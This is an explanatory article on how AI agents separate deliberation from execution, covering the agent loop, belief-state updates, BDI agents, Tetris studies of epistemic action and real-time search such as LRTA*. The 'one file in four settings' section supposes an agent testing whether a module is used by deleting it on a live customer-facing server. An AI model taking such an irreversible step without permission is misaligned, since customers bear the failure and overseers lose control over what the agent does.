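# Deliberation and execution in AI agents

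## What deliberation and execution mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result. The environment can be a building, a game board or the files on a programmer's computer. Deliberation is whatever the agent does to choose better, and execution is carrying out a chosen course to bring about its result. Deliberation often happens inside the agent and execution outside it. But when an agent acts to find something out, the action is part of its deliberation, even though it happens in the environment and may change it. Such cases matter to people who supervise agents, since they tend to let an agent reason freely and restrict what it does.

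### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and changing software. The user types a request, such as to add a diagram to a project's README. A program on the user's machine combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools to form a prompt, then sends it to a language model. The model produces either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the program to do something, such as run a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

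The language model produces text and never touches a file itself. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In Anthropic's guide *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the term covers the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of what the model gets to read. Before a tool call, the model often writes out some reasoning, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Codex keeps these traces, encrypted but with a readable summary, in the same running list as the tool calls and their outputs.

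The theory of such loops is older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from the state, which is how the world stands at a given moment. An agent rarely sees the state itself. It gets an observation, and several states may produce the same one, as when a robot in an office building reaches a junction that looks like four others. The agent therefore keeps a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in, and revises it after each action *a* and observation *o*:

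b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state *s*, T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action leads from *s* to *s′*, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of then observing *o*. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For example, a robot is in a corridor of four squares. The goal is in the third square, and the robot cannot tell the other three apart, so it starts by giving each of those three a probability of one third. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction. If the robot moves east twice and still does not see the goal, its probability for the easternmost square rises to 0.736, because the moves would very likely have brought it to the goal from either of the other two squares.

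T and O together make up a world model, an account of how the environment responds that lets an agent predict outcomes without acting. In place of these tables, a language-model agent has what it learned in training about how files and programs behave, plus any notes it has written along the way. A plan is a course of action that the agent decides on before taking it. The simplest plan is a list of steps, but Kaelbling and colleagues, whose robot often ends up somewhere other than intended, prefer a rule that gives an action for every situation.

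### Sensing, planning and acting

In the older picture of an intelligent machine, sensing, planning and execution happened in sequence. The standard example is Shakey, a robot conceived in the mid-1960s, which perceived its world, planned how to reach a goal and acted to carry out the plan (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that this was still the dominant design for mobile robots in the mid-1980s. Information flowed in one direction, from a sensing system that built a world model, to a planner that turned the model and a goal into a plan, to an execution system that ran the plan much as a computer runs a program. Any intelligence the machine had was in the planner, and researchers found execution too easy to be interesting.

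Planning takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. And when one step has an unexpected outcome, the remaining steps run in a situation they weren't designed for. Roboticists called the second problem "running researcher syndrome", after the sight of someone chasing a robot to press its emergency stop button. Gat says both problems arise because the machine's stored picture of the world no longer matches the world.

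Rodney Brooks went to the other extreme and built robots with no plans and as little stored information as possible, on the principle that the world is its own best model. The robots were fast, but they depended entirely on their sensors, and a sonar can miss a wall that the robot detected a second ago and should have kept in memory. Several groups then independently developed a compromise with three layers running at once: a controller that reacts without memory, a sequencer that records what has happened, and a deliberator that makes predictions and can run slowly. In that design the robot keeps moving while it plans, so deliberation and execution no longer alternate.

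A different repair came from philosophy. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observed that AI planners typically built their plans before execution and separately from it, as though the world would not change in the meantime. They proposed that a plan should also limit how much thinking remains to be done. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. A filter removes the incompatible options, and an override lets a few of them back in when something important has come up. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes a traveller who has booked a trip to a Broadway musical and then hears that a favourite artist will play near home. The override puts the concert back among the options without deciding in its favour. The override must also take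 less computation than deliberation itself, or the agent might as well deliberate afresh each time.

This became the belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent keeps separate records of what it takes to be true, what it wants to achieve and what it has committed to doing. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes the design as a loop. On each pass, the agent generates options, a "deliberate" procedure selects some of them as intentions, and an "execute" procedure carries out the next action if one is due. The agent then takes in new events and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

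An agent that reconsiders its plan at every step spends its time calculating while the world may change, but one that never reconsiders will continue with a plan that can no longer work. In an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, Rao and Georgeff had the scheduling software keep to its landing order until every aircraft had landed or it determined that the next one could not make its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reconsider. Language-model agents involve the same trade-off. Interleaved agents reason again after every observation, while plan-then-execute agents write the whole plan first.

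Separating the two procedures was useful engineering, but it sorts steps by which part of the program runs them. An action taken only to measure the wind would go through "execute" like any other, even though its purpose is to help the agent choose. The field's terminology can obscure this. In their course slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) use "deliberation" only for deciding what to achieve and call working out how to achieve it "means-ends reasoning". In the wider sense, deliberation includes both, along with anything the agent does in the world to make a better choice.

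### Why inside and outside is a poor test

Deliberation and execution are hard to separate in current AI agents because some deliberation happens through tool calls. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool for updating its plan, so the model revises its intentions by the same mechanism it uses to edit a file. In March 2025 Anthropic described a tool named "think", which only adds the model's thought to a log. Willison's *The "think" tool* describes it as doing "nothing at all". On simulated airline customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 57% of attempts with the tool and a prompt containing worked examples of how to reason, compared with 37% with neither. A good part of the improvement came from the examples, since the model did less well with the tool alone. Anthropic now recommends that, in most cases, the model do this reasoning before it starts its response instead. The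 same kind of thinking would then be classed as deliberation rather than execution, although its purpose has not changed.

It is also unclear where the agent ends and its environment begins. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which the "brain" is the model with its harness, and the "hands" are the tools and the closed environments where code runs. The record of everything that has happened is stored outside both. A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the harness fetches parts of the record when the model needs them. Whether that counts as remembering or observing depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, and the answer seems to matter little.

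The boundary between reasoning and tool calls is still useful for permission checks. An agent can't delete a file just by writing a sentence in its reasoning trace. The harness has to carry out a tool call, so it is a sensible place for a check. Codex has one, with instructions about which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask the user. But a check based only on whether a step is a tool call would treat using the "think" tool the same way as deleting a database.

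### One file in four settings

A programmer has asked an agent to tidy up a project. An old module for converting dates looks unused, and the agent has to find out whether anything still uses it.

The agent can reason about whether any other file loads the module. It has read most of the code, and it goes through the other files in its reasoning trace and finds none that do. This takes little compute, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the agent's world model. Some programs build a file's name while they run, and in those cases the agent can't find the name by reading the code.

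It can also copy the project into a sandbox, delete the file there and run the project's tests. A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment, meant to keep anything done in it from affecting the real one. If a test fails, the error message will usually point to the part of the program that needed the module. But the tests can miss uses of the module outside the sandbox. If a billing job on the company's server uses it every night, the tests could pass and the agent could wrongly conclude that nothing needs the module.

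The agent can instead delete the file in the project itself, run the tests, and restore the file if they fail. It can restore the file because the project is under version control, which means that software stores earlier versions of its files. The test now covers local databases and settings that were missing from the copy, but it still does not cover the billing job.

Last, the agent can delete the file on the live server that customers depend on. This test leaves nothing out, but if the file turns out to matter, customers experience the failure as the agent discovers it.

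The agent may issue the same command for the same reason in the copy, the project and the live system. A test closer to the live system gives better evidence but can do more damage. To tell the cases apart, one has to ask where the step happens, what it changes, whether anyone can undo it, and what it is for.

| Setting | Where does it happen? | What does it change? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
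| Reasoning | In the reasoning trace | Only the trace | There is nothing to undo |
| Deletion in a copy | In a sandbox | The copy | Yes, by discarding the copy, if the sandbox was really closed |
| Deletion under version control | In the working project | The programmer's files | Yes, if the stored history includes the file |
| Deletion on the live system | On the server customers use | The service | The file perhaps, the consequences no |

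The live deletion counts as irreversible even if someone restores the file from a backup within minutes, because the state of the world also includes the wrong invoices sent in the meantime, and restoring the file doesn't recall them.

Purpose has no column because in every row the agent is trying to learn whether anything needs the file. If the programmer had simply told it to delete the module, the same command in the same project would have been execution, though the answers to the other three questions would be unchanged. Someone can answer those three by inspecting the environment, but purpose is harder to determine because it depends on what the agent intends to do with the result.

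### How an action can serve thought

An action can give the agent information it lacked, as when a failed test reveals which part of the program loads the date module. It can do part of the computation, as when the test run follows thousands of connections between files that the agent would otherwise have to trace line by line. It can also give the agent more time to deliberate. Rao and Georgeff list "hold" among the instructions an air-traffic system can give, and while an aircraft circles, the software has longer to work out the landing order. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who studied people playing Tetris, used the term epistemic action for a physical action meant to make the actor's own thinking easier, faster or more reliable. A pragmatic action is meant to bring the world closer to the goal.

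The test run both provides information and does computation the agent would otherwise do itself, so it need not be classed as only one or the other. Actions that serve thought are no easier to separate from actions that serve the goal. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish them, because "every action has both types of effect". A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that drives into a dead end learns that the dead end is there. The robot in the corridor moved east to reach the goal, and it learned where it was from its two failures.

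Their agent doesn't need the distinction because it has a complete model of its world and a single quantity to maximise, the reward it expects over time. It can therefore compare what a step teaches with what the step achieves on one scale. A person deciding whether to let an agent go ahead has neither the model nor the scale, so it is still useful for them to ask how much of a step's purpose is to learn something, provided the answer can be "partly". The deletion under version control, for example, begins as an experiment. If the tests pass, the agent has no reason to restore the file, and the same deletion also does the tidying up that the programmer asked for.

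## Actions people take in order to think

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, chose Tetris for two reasons. Every keystroke brings a piece closer to its final place or takes it further away, so a move in the wrong direction is easy to spot. The game also leaves players little time, so one would expect them to waste as few moves as possible. Kirsh and Maglio argued that if people act in order to think even in Tetris, they probably do so almost everywhere.

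### Tetris moves that no plan required

Pieces made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen ten squares wide and thirty high. The player can move a piece one square to either side, rotate it a quarter turn anticlockwise, or drop it straight to the bottom. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when unfinished rows reach the top. A piece falls one square every 200 milliseconds at first and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest.

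Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keystroke and the state of the board for Tetris players from intermediate to expert level. Their earlier report on the project, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), drew on more than 30 people playing six games. To find out which moves needed explaining, they wrote a program, RoboTetris, based on the classical view of skilled behaviour. Before it presses a key, the program takes in the image, encodes the piece and the outline of the pile, searches for the best place and works out the shortest series of keystrokes to get there.

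If people played like this, a piece with four orientations would need zero to three turns, and 1.5 on average, because it appears in a random orientation and is equally likely to end in any of the four. Players turned their pieces more than that. They also began turning in earnest 400 to 600 milliseconds after a piece appeared, before anyone could have finished choosing a place for it. Occasionally a player turned a piece within 100 milliseconds, while part of it was still above the top of the screen.

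The extra turns players make in Tetris are probably not wrong guesses that they later correct. Some AI planners do start on a best guess and correct it later, which makes sense when the world is unpredictable. In Tetris, a turn always has the same effect, so starting early can only save time. A wrong guess loses time, because pieces turn in only one direction and the player needs one to three more turns to recover. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that this takes between 75 and 750 milliseconds. If wrong guesses explained the extra turns, even experts would often be guessing wrong, and they would do better to wait.

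Kirsh and Maglio concluded that players turn pieces partly to make the decision easier. They define an action as epistemic if its primary function is to reduce the memory needed for thinking, the number of mental steps or the chance of error. Someone who puts a key in a shoe no longer has to remember to take it, and someone who partly sorts the nuts and bolts before assembling something has less searching to do later. Kirsh and Maglio also count scouting unfamiliar ground before choosing where to camp, although scouting supplies information and doesn't obviously reduce any of the three.

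Tetris players can turn a partly hidden piece to find out what shape it is. At medium speed a piece may take about half a second to come fully into view, and until then several shapes can look the same. Turning the piece reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Some of these lookalikes enter the screen in different columns, so a player could in principle use the column to tell them apart. Players turned a partly visible piece more often when the column didn't help identify it. When the column did help, they turned the piece no more often than one whose shape was already clear. Yet in interviews, no player reported noticing that pieces enter in different columns.

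In the clearest example, Tetris players sometimes moved a piece to the wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count the squares to the column they wanted. They did this before only about 1% of drops. But the move can't be a step towards the goal, because it takes the piece away from its intended column. It was also more common when the piece had further to fall, which makes the column harder to judge. Experts normally dropped pieces from an average of about 16 squares up, but from about 20 when they had gone to the wall first. For intermediate players, the averages were 13 and 19.

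### Turning a piece on the screen or in the mind

Most extra turns happen once the whole piece is visible, so they can't be a search for hidden squares. Kirsh and Maglio explain these turns mainly by speed. A player can turn a piece on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200. Their estimate comes from a pilot test with three players, one intermediate, one advanced and one expert. Each player saw two pieces side by side at different angles and pressed a button to indicate whether they were the same shape or mirror images. Players took longer to answer when the angle between the pieces was greater, as expected if they were mentally turning one of them.

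The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between turning a piece mentally and turning it on the screen. The time for each answer includes recognising both pieces, comparing them and pressing the button, as well as any mental turning. Kirsh and Maglio plotted the average times on a scale from 0.6 to 1.3 seconds, for angles from zero to a half turn, so each further quarter turn seems to have added at most about 350 milliseconds. They also allow an extra 200 milliseconds for choosing the rotate key, which brings a turn on the screen to about 300 milliseconds. On those figures, the two methods take nearly the same time. In 1992, they also could not rule out that one of their players recognised an L-shaped piece equally fast at any angle, in which case he had no mental turning to avoid.

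The memory argument doesn't depend on these timings. A player who turns a piece mentally has to maintain the image while remembering which part of the pile to compare it with and which fits they have already tried. Turning the piece on the screen means they don't have to hold the rotated image in memory. It may also reduce the number of squares they need to check. Kirsh and Maglio calculated that someone who efficiently identifies a piece by checking one square at a time may need three checks, but never more than two if they can turn the piece between checks. They had no direct evidence that players follow this procedure.

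### Undone moves increase with practice

If the extra turns are mistakes, players should make fewer of them as they improve. Two years later, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh followed two people who had never played Tetris through about 20 hours of practice each. The researchers compared only the slow parts of games, so that beginners and experts faced the same speed. They counted a turn as extra if it was not on the shortest path from the piece's starting position to its final one.

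They report the extra turns in detail for one of the two players. As a beginner he made extra turns with 4% of pieces, at intermediate level with 5% and as an expert with 7%. Meanwhile he was getting faster in the way people do at most skills, following a power law:

T = B · N^(−α)

Here T is the time an action takes, N is the number of half-hours of practice, and B and α are constants that Maglio and Kirsh fitted to the data. For the time between his keystrokes, B was 488 milliseconds and α was 0.214. The fitted curve falls from 488 milliseconds in the first half-hour to about 224 in the thirty-eighth and last, and he took more detours over the same period.

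Maglio and Kirsh considered two kinds of error that could explain the extra turns. They argued that slips of the finger should affect all shapes equally, but the extra turns were concentrated on a few. If the player was confusing a piece with its mirror image, he should have made more extra turns when only the mirror image would have fitted well, but he didn't. They also looked at when he first had the piece in its final orientation. Normally this was after about 1,120 milliseconds, roughly when he settled on an orientation. When he went on to make extra turns, he first reached the final orientation after about 700 milliseconds, so he was probably still deciding.

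The study's argument against slips is weaker than its argument against confusion. A shape that needs more turns gives a player more chances to press once too often. Someone who taps quickly will reach the right orientation early and then overshoot it, which would produce the same timing. The study does show that, in this player's case at least, undone moves aren't a reliable sign of poor skill. It's less informative about what the moves were for, and once he was an expert, 93% of his pieces involved no extra turns.

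### Whether another look is worth the keystrokes

An extra turn helps only if the benefit of the new view outweighs the extra keystrokes. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, tried to measure both with 15 students. Each trial showed five to seven falling pieces in sequence, for 250 milliseconds each, and then a test piece above a board. The student had to decide whether the test piece would fit, either as it was or after one turn. In some trials, an earlier item in the sequence previewed the test piece, the board or both.

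Students took 528 milliseconds on average with a preview and 673 without. Maglio and colleagues also wanted to know how much mental work a student could do per unit of time, and for this they used the hazard function:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of answering at time *t*, and S(t) is the probability of not having answered by then. The ratio measures how likely a student still working is to answer in the next instant. A preview raised it by 37.8%, which they interpret as an increase in mental capacity. The benefit grew with the time between preview and test.

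To estimate how much time an extra turn would add, they sometimes replaced the test piece with an instruction to press a key. They doubled the average time people took to press it, to cover the extra turn and its correction, and expressed the result as a percentage of the 4.4 seconds that each trial lasted anyway. The percentage gain in capacity was larger than the percentage increase in time at every delay after the preview.

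The preview saved 145 milliseconds, which is less time than it takes to turn a piece once and turn it back. That requires at least two keystrokes, and four with some pieces. Two keystrokes take about 500 milliseconds at the average pace in the 1994 study and 150 at the fastest. However, an expert can keep thinking while pressing keys, and Maglio and colleagues note that experts would press them faster than these students did. The experiment is good evidence that another look at a piece helps people judge it, but not that players save time overall by turning the piece themselves, since the students never turned any.

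Letting people use their hands doesn't always help much. In *Interactive Skill in Scrabble*, Maglio, Matlock and colleagues gave 20 students seven letter tiles and five minutes to find words. Students found an average of 20.7 words when they could move the tiles and 19.3 when they couldn't. With EMTGPEA, moving the tiles seemed to help a great deal (23.3 words against 16.0). With RDLOSNA, the averages went the other way (18.1 against 22.6), although that difference could have been chance. Maglio and colleagues' explanation is that the words in EMTGPEA are rarer and therefore harder to find in the head. But no student worked on the same letters both with and without moving the tiles, so the two high averages (23.3 and 22.6) apparently came from the same ten students, who may just have been better at finding words.

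### Acting to plan and acting to learn

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle without time pressure. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, taking one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With five disks, the shortest solution takes 31 moves. In *Thinking by Doing?*, Neth and Payne had 44 psychology students each solve six of these puzzles on a computer.

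Half the students had an exploration mode. While they held down the Shift key, their moves did not count towards the score, and when they let go, the disks returned to where they had been. This removed the main difficulty of the Tetris studies. Students in this mode knew that the software would reverse every move, so they could gain only knowledge from those moves. Students may also have moved disks in the ordinary mode just to see what would happen, but the software could not separate those moves from the rest.

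Neth and Payne wanted to distinguish two reasons for exploring. In acting to plan, a person tries something out to solve the current problem, for instance to see whether a sequence of moves brings them closer to a solution. In acting to learn, a person makes extra moves to understand the task and do better on later problems. Neth and Payne told half the students to use as few moves as possible on every puzzle. They told the other half to do so only on the last three, so that these students could treat the first three as practice.

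Researchers found good evidence that people act in order to plan. Among students who had to save moves throughout, those with an exploration mode used fewer counted moves than those without one. Including the moves they took back, they made more moves per puzzle, an average of 68.7 compared with 55.1, though this difference could be due to chance. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

Students showed no clear sign of acting to learn. They kept exploring until the last puzzle and didn't get better at it. Each exploratory move saved about 0.5 counted moves on the first puzzle and 0.7 on the last, with no trend in between. Students with the relaxed instruction explored more in the second half of the experiment, when their moves had begun to matter, than in the first half, when they could have practised freely. They seem to have explored when it would help them straight away.

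The relaxed instruction also didn't work as expected for students without the exploration mode. Neth and Payne had predicted that these students would make extra moves on the first three puzzles and do better on the last three as a result. They did improve on the last three, but they hadn't made extra moves earlier. They may have tried harder once the score counted, since, unlike the comparison group, they didn't speed up. Or they may, by chance, have been abler students.

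Neth and Payne suggest that people seldom need to act in order to learn, because they already learn by solving problems in the ordinary way. Acting can even hinder learning. In an earlier experiment by Trudel and Payne, people who could press the buttons of a digital watch only a limited number of times learned to use it better than people with no limit. Limiting people's actions can evidently make them think more before they act.

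### The objection that the categories overlap

Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, finds valuable insights in this research but argues that the two categories overlap so much that the distinction is flawed. Epistemic and pragmatic actions may not be types of action in the same sense, and "pragmatic action" may hardly be a type at all. Loader warns that the term "epistemic" stops being useful if it covers too many things.

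In Tetris, the same action can be both pragmatic and epistemic. Kirsh and Maglio themselves point out that turning a piece towards its final orientation may also help the player identify it. Neth and Müller (2008), in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*, add the harder case of a player who turns a piece only to recognise it. Recognition is then the player's goal and the turn achieves it, so the turn could be called pragmatic. In mental arithmetic, where the goal is to know the answer, every step towards the goal looks epistemic. Almost any action could also be called epistemic, because the actor learns something from it, even if only that it worked.

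Kirsh and Maglio define epistemic actions by their primary function, which helps keep the term from stretching to cover every action that reveals something. An effect counts as an action's function only if it explains why the person acted. One test is whether the person would still have acted if they had already known what they would learn from it. A Tetris player who drops a piece sees where it lands, but would have dropped it anyway. Moving a piece to the wall to check its column, however, would be pointless for a player who was already sure of the column. Overlap between functions is also less of a problem, because a single rotation can have two functions and the definition requires only that one be the main one.

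If a single turn both identifies a piece and puts it in its final orientation, and either reason would have been enough to make the turn, neither function is clearly primary. The definition also doesn't specify the goal, so Neth and Müller fix one first, such as getting a high score. Relative to that goal, they call an action epistemic if it serves only a subgoal, it changes something in the actor's surroundings, and the actor could have done something mental instead.

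This definition covers the player who turns a piece to recognise it, because recognising it is only a subgoal of getting a high score. But requiring that the action have a mental alternative seems too strict. Mental rotation can't reveal squares that haven't appeared on the screen yet, so turning a half-hidden piece would not qualify, though it is one of Kirsh and Maglio's best examples. Scouting for a campsite would fail for the same reason. The definition would also exclude an AI agent that runs a project's tests to find out what happens on a machine it can't inspect, while including one that runs them to avoid tracing the connections between files. Yet both agents are acting in order to choose better.

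Neth and Müller also treat the choice of goal as a tool for analysis, and they don't think there is always one correct choice. So two people can classify the same keystroke differently without either being wrong. Loader's objection is therefore a good reason not to sort actions into two separate categories, but it is a weaker objection to treating the difference as a matter of degree, once the goal is specified.

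### What the moves alone reveal

An observer who saw only the keystrokes and the board could identify every detour, but only after the piece had landed, because the shortest path depends on where the player finally put it. Before then, the observer couldn't distinguish a rotation that the player would later undo from any other.

With enough games, the observer could also infer the purpose of some moves. Players turned half-hidden pieces more often when they had no other way to identify them, and they moved pieces to the wall more often when the drop was longer. These patterns are hard to explain unless the moves supply information. To find them, the observer must know what the player could see and compare cases in which the player's uncertainty differs.

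A single extra turn reveals much less, since it could be a slip, a change of plan or an attempt to get a better look. Even an observer who knew that the turn helped the player think could not tell from the keystroke how it helped. Kirsh and Maglio list five possible uses of a turn, from exposing hidden squares to matching the piece with the pile. They compare this with shopping for a camera, where anyone who knows how prices vary can work out the value of visiting one more shop without knowing how the shopper thinks. But the value of turning a piece half a second after it appears depends on what the player is working out at that moment.

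Asking players why they made a move wouldn't necessarily reveal its purpose. The Tetris players used the entry columns without being aware of them. In the Scrabble experiment, almost all the students who hardly moved their tiles said they could rearrange the letters faster in their heads, which Maglio and colleagues believe is usually false. The Tower of Hanoi software showed when students were exploring, because they had to press a key first, but Neth and Payne still had to compare groups over six puzzles to judge whether the students were planning or learning.

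## Solving a puzzle by trial and error, in the head and in the world

A search algorithm's moves are easier to explain than a Tetris player's, because anyone can read the rule that selects the algorithm's moves. A program can use the same rule to try moves on a world model and then carry out only the ones that worked, or to make every attempt in the world. Both may lead to the same solution, but in the world the program has to undo each attempt that fails.

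### Depth-first search on a map and on foot

Depth-first search is a simple, orderly form of trial and error. The searcher makes a move it hasn't tried, then another from the new position, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of untried moves. If it runs out, it backtracks to the last position that has an untried move and tries it.

Suppose a robot is at a junction with three corridors, each four squares long. The first two are dead ends, and the third has an exit on its last square. A program with a map can search the corridors in memory. When it reaches the end of the first one, it continues from the junction without retracing the four squares, because the junction is still in memory. After examining twelve squares, it has a plan of four moves, and the robot drives four squares to follow it.

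A robot without a map can run the same search by driving. It goes four squares into the first corridor and four back, does the same in the second, and reaches the exit after 20 moves. It examines the same twelve squares in the same order, but uses eight moves to return to the junction. It also has to remember where it has been. In Weinman's *Lab*, a class exercise, students play a blind agent running this algorithm and have to draw a diagram as they go to backtrack correctly.

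The difference grows with methods that switch between distant positions. *Agent-Centered Search* (Koenig, 1996) points out that a search in memory can "jump around in the state space", while an agent in the world has to travel to any state it wants to explore. If the searcher looks at the first square of every corridor, then the second square of every corridor, and so on, it still examines twelve squares on the map. The robot would need 56 moves because it has to return to the junction each time. Depth-first search suits a moving agent better because the next thing to try is usually close by.

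Koenig adds that going back can take much more effort than going forward, and that an agent may not have learned how to undo what it did. Students had neither problem in the exploration mode of the Tower of Hanoi experiment, so they could backtrack as easily as a program with a map can.

### Learning real-time A*

Depth-first search doesn't use any estimate of where the goal is. Many search programs have a heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal from each position. If the estimates are wrong, an agent that always moves to the most promising neighbour can move back and forth between two squares for ever. Korf (1987), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, introduced an algorithm for agents that must move before they have found a complete solution. In a 1988 paper with the same main title, Korf added a version that improves with experience, called learning real-time A* (LRTA*). Later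 papers usually cite his 1990 journal article for LRTA*.

In its simplest form, LRTA* repeats three steps until it reaches the goal. It looks at each neighbouring position and adds the cost of moving there to that neighbour's estimate. If the smallest of these sums is higher than the estimate for the current position, it raises the current estimate to match. Then it moves to the neighbour with the smallest sum. The update is:

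h(s) = max( h(s), minₙ [ c(s, n) + h(n) ] )

Here h(s) is the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the current position *s*, *n* runs over its neighbours, and c(s, n) is the cost of moving from *s* to *n*. The update reflects the fact that the agent can't be closer to the goal than its best neighbour allows. The max ensures that estimates can only rise, and follows the version in *On Backtracking in Real-time Heuristic Search* (Bulitko and Bulitko, 2009). Korf's 1988 version overwrites the old estimate instead, which makes no difference in the example below.

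The example is a corridor of six squares, D–C–S–E–F–G, where each move adds 1 to the distance. The agent starts at S and must reach G. The corridor is folded, so that D, C and S lie in a row directly above G, F and E, with a wall between the rows everywhere except between S and E. The agent initially estimates each square's distance to G as the number of steps a chess king would need if there were no wall: D = 1, C = 1, S = 2, E = 2, F = 1 and G = 0. These estimates are correct for E, F and G, but the true distances from D, C and S are 5, 4 and 3, so the dead end through C to D looks like the quickest way to the goal.

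| Move | Agent at | Sum for each neighbour | Estimate for current square | Moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | C: 1 + 1 = 2; E: 1 + 2 = 3 | stays at 2 | C |
| 2 | C | D: 1 + 1 = 2; S: 1 + 2 = 3 | rises from 1 to 2 | D |
| 3 | D | C: 1 + 2 = 3 | rises from 1 to 3 | C |
| 4 | C | D: 1 + 3 = 4; S: 1 + 2 = 3 | rises from 2 to 3 | S |
| 5 | S | C: 1 + 3 = 4; E: 1 + 2 = 3 | rises from 2 to 3 | E |
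| 6 | E | S: 1 + 3 = 4; F: 1 + 1 = 2 | stays at 2 | F |
| 7 | F | E: 1 + 2 = 3; G: 1 + 0 = 1 | stays at 1 | G |

The agent takes seven moves where three would have been enough, but it improves its estimates for D, C and S, all of which are now 3. If it starts again from S with these estimates, the sum for C is 4 and the sum for E is 3, so it goes straight to the goal in three moves. With the original estimates, it would repeat the same seven moves. The new estimates for D and C are still too low, but they are high enough to keep an agent at S out of the dead end.

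The agent entered the dead end because LRTA* always picks the move that looks best for reaching the goal. Its moves are therefore pragmatic by Kirsh and Maglio's definition, and the learning is a by-product. An observer who knew the layout and saw only the walk to D and back might well have mistaken it for scouting.

### Why the agent gets out, and whether it should turn back sooner

Korf proved that the agent can't stay in a loop for ever. If it did, it would keep returning to the position in the loop with the lowest estimate. The next position has an estimate at least as high, and the move there has a positive cost, so the update raises the lowest estimate. Each lap raises it further, until leaving the loop looks better than continuing. The proof requires a finite number of positions, a positive cost for every move and a goal that the agent can reach from every position.

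He also proved that with enough practice the estimates become exact along every shortest path from a starting position to the goal. The proof assumes that the initial estimates are never too high, that the starting positions vary at random, and that the agent breaks ties at random. If an estimate is too high, the agent may never visit the position and so never correct it. This is why LRTA* stores the best sum. Korf's earlier algorithm stored the second best, which is a good estimate of how far the agent would have to go if it turned round and tried something else. That works for a single trip, but it can leave some estimates too high for later trips.

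An agent could also turn back as soon as it finds that an estimate was wrong. Bulitko and Bulitko examine this idea, which comes from Shue and Zamani's SLA* algorithm. Whenever SLA* raises the estimate for its current position, it returns to the previous position. In the corridor, it would go from S to C, raise the estimate for C and step back to S. There it would raise the estimate for S to 3 and, having no earlier position to return to, look again. C and E would now be tied. It would reach the goal in five moves altogether if it picked E, or nine if it picked C.

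Stepping back lets the agent correct the estimate for the earlier position and choose differently there. Some other algorithms correct earlier estimates in memory, which takes no moves but leaves the agent where it is. Bulitko and Bulitko proved limits on the length of the route that algorithms that step back can produce, depending on how much they may learn before they must turn back. The limit generally grows exponentially with the amount of learning allowed, but only linearly in a special case. These results don't settle whether turning back early is worthwhile for a robot, because the route length excludes the moves spent going back.

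### Planning a little before each move

If the agent had known the layout of the corridor, it could have gone through the seven steps in memory and then walked three squares. LRTA* works equally well with simulated moves. Running it with real moves is most useful when the agent doesn't have a map or has to move before it can finish a search.

Koenig calls the general approach agent-centered search. The agent searches in memory, but only among positions near its current one, then commits to an action, observes the result and searches again from there. A planner that has to finish planning before the first move must prepare for everything that might happen. By acting early, an agent can find out which of these things happens and ignore the rest. Programs for two-player games had long worked like this, since they can't search to the end of the game, and Korf took the idea from them.

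How far the agent looks ahead determines how much of the trial and error takes place in memory. An agent in the corridor with a map and a lookahead of three moves would see G from S and never enter the dead end. Korf measured the effect on sliding-tile puzzles, where the player rearranges numbered tiles by sliding them one at a time into the empty space. With eight tiles, looking ten moves ahead required generating about 92 positions per move. The solutions averaged 42 moves, twice the shortest possible. With fifteen tiles, a solution twice the shortest length required looking 22 moves ahead and evaluating about 2,600 positions per move. With 24 tiles, about 4,000 positions per move gave solutions of around 400 moves, and Korf estimated that 100 moves would have been enough.

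### How much worse than the shortest route

These comparisons divide the number of moves an agent made by the number it would have needed with full knowledge. The competitive ratio of a strategy is the largest value this ratio can take across all layouts consistent with what the agent knows at the start. The agent in the folded corridor made 7 moves when 3 would have been enough, a ratio of about 2.3. The robot at the junction made 20 when 4 would have been enough, a ratio of 5. It couldn't have done worse in that building, because the exit was in the last corridor it tried. With *m* corridors of equal length and the exit at the end of one of them, depth-first search has a competitive ratio of 2m − 1.

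In *Online Searching*, Jaillet and Stafford study this kind of problem, in which a searcher has to find an exit on one of several branches that meet only at the start. They also examine how much it helps to learn something before setting out. In the three-corridor building, knowing the right corridor would reduce the ratio from 5 to 1 and save up to 16 moves.

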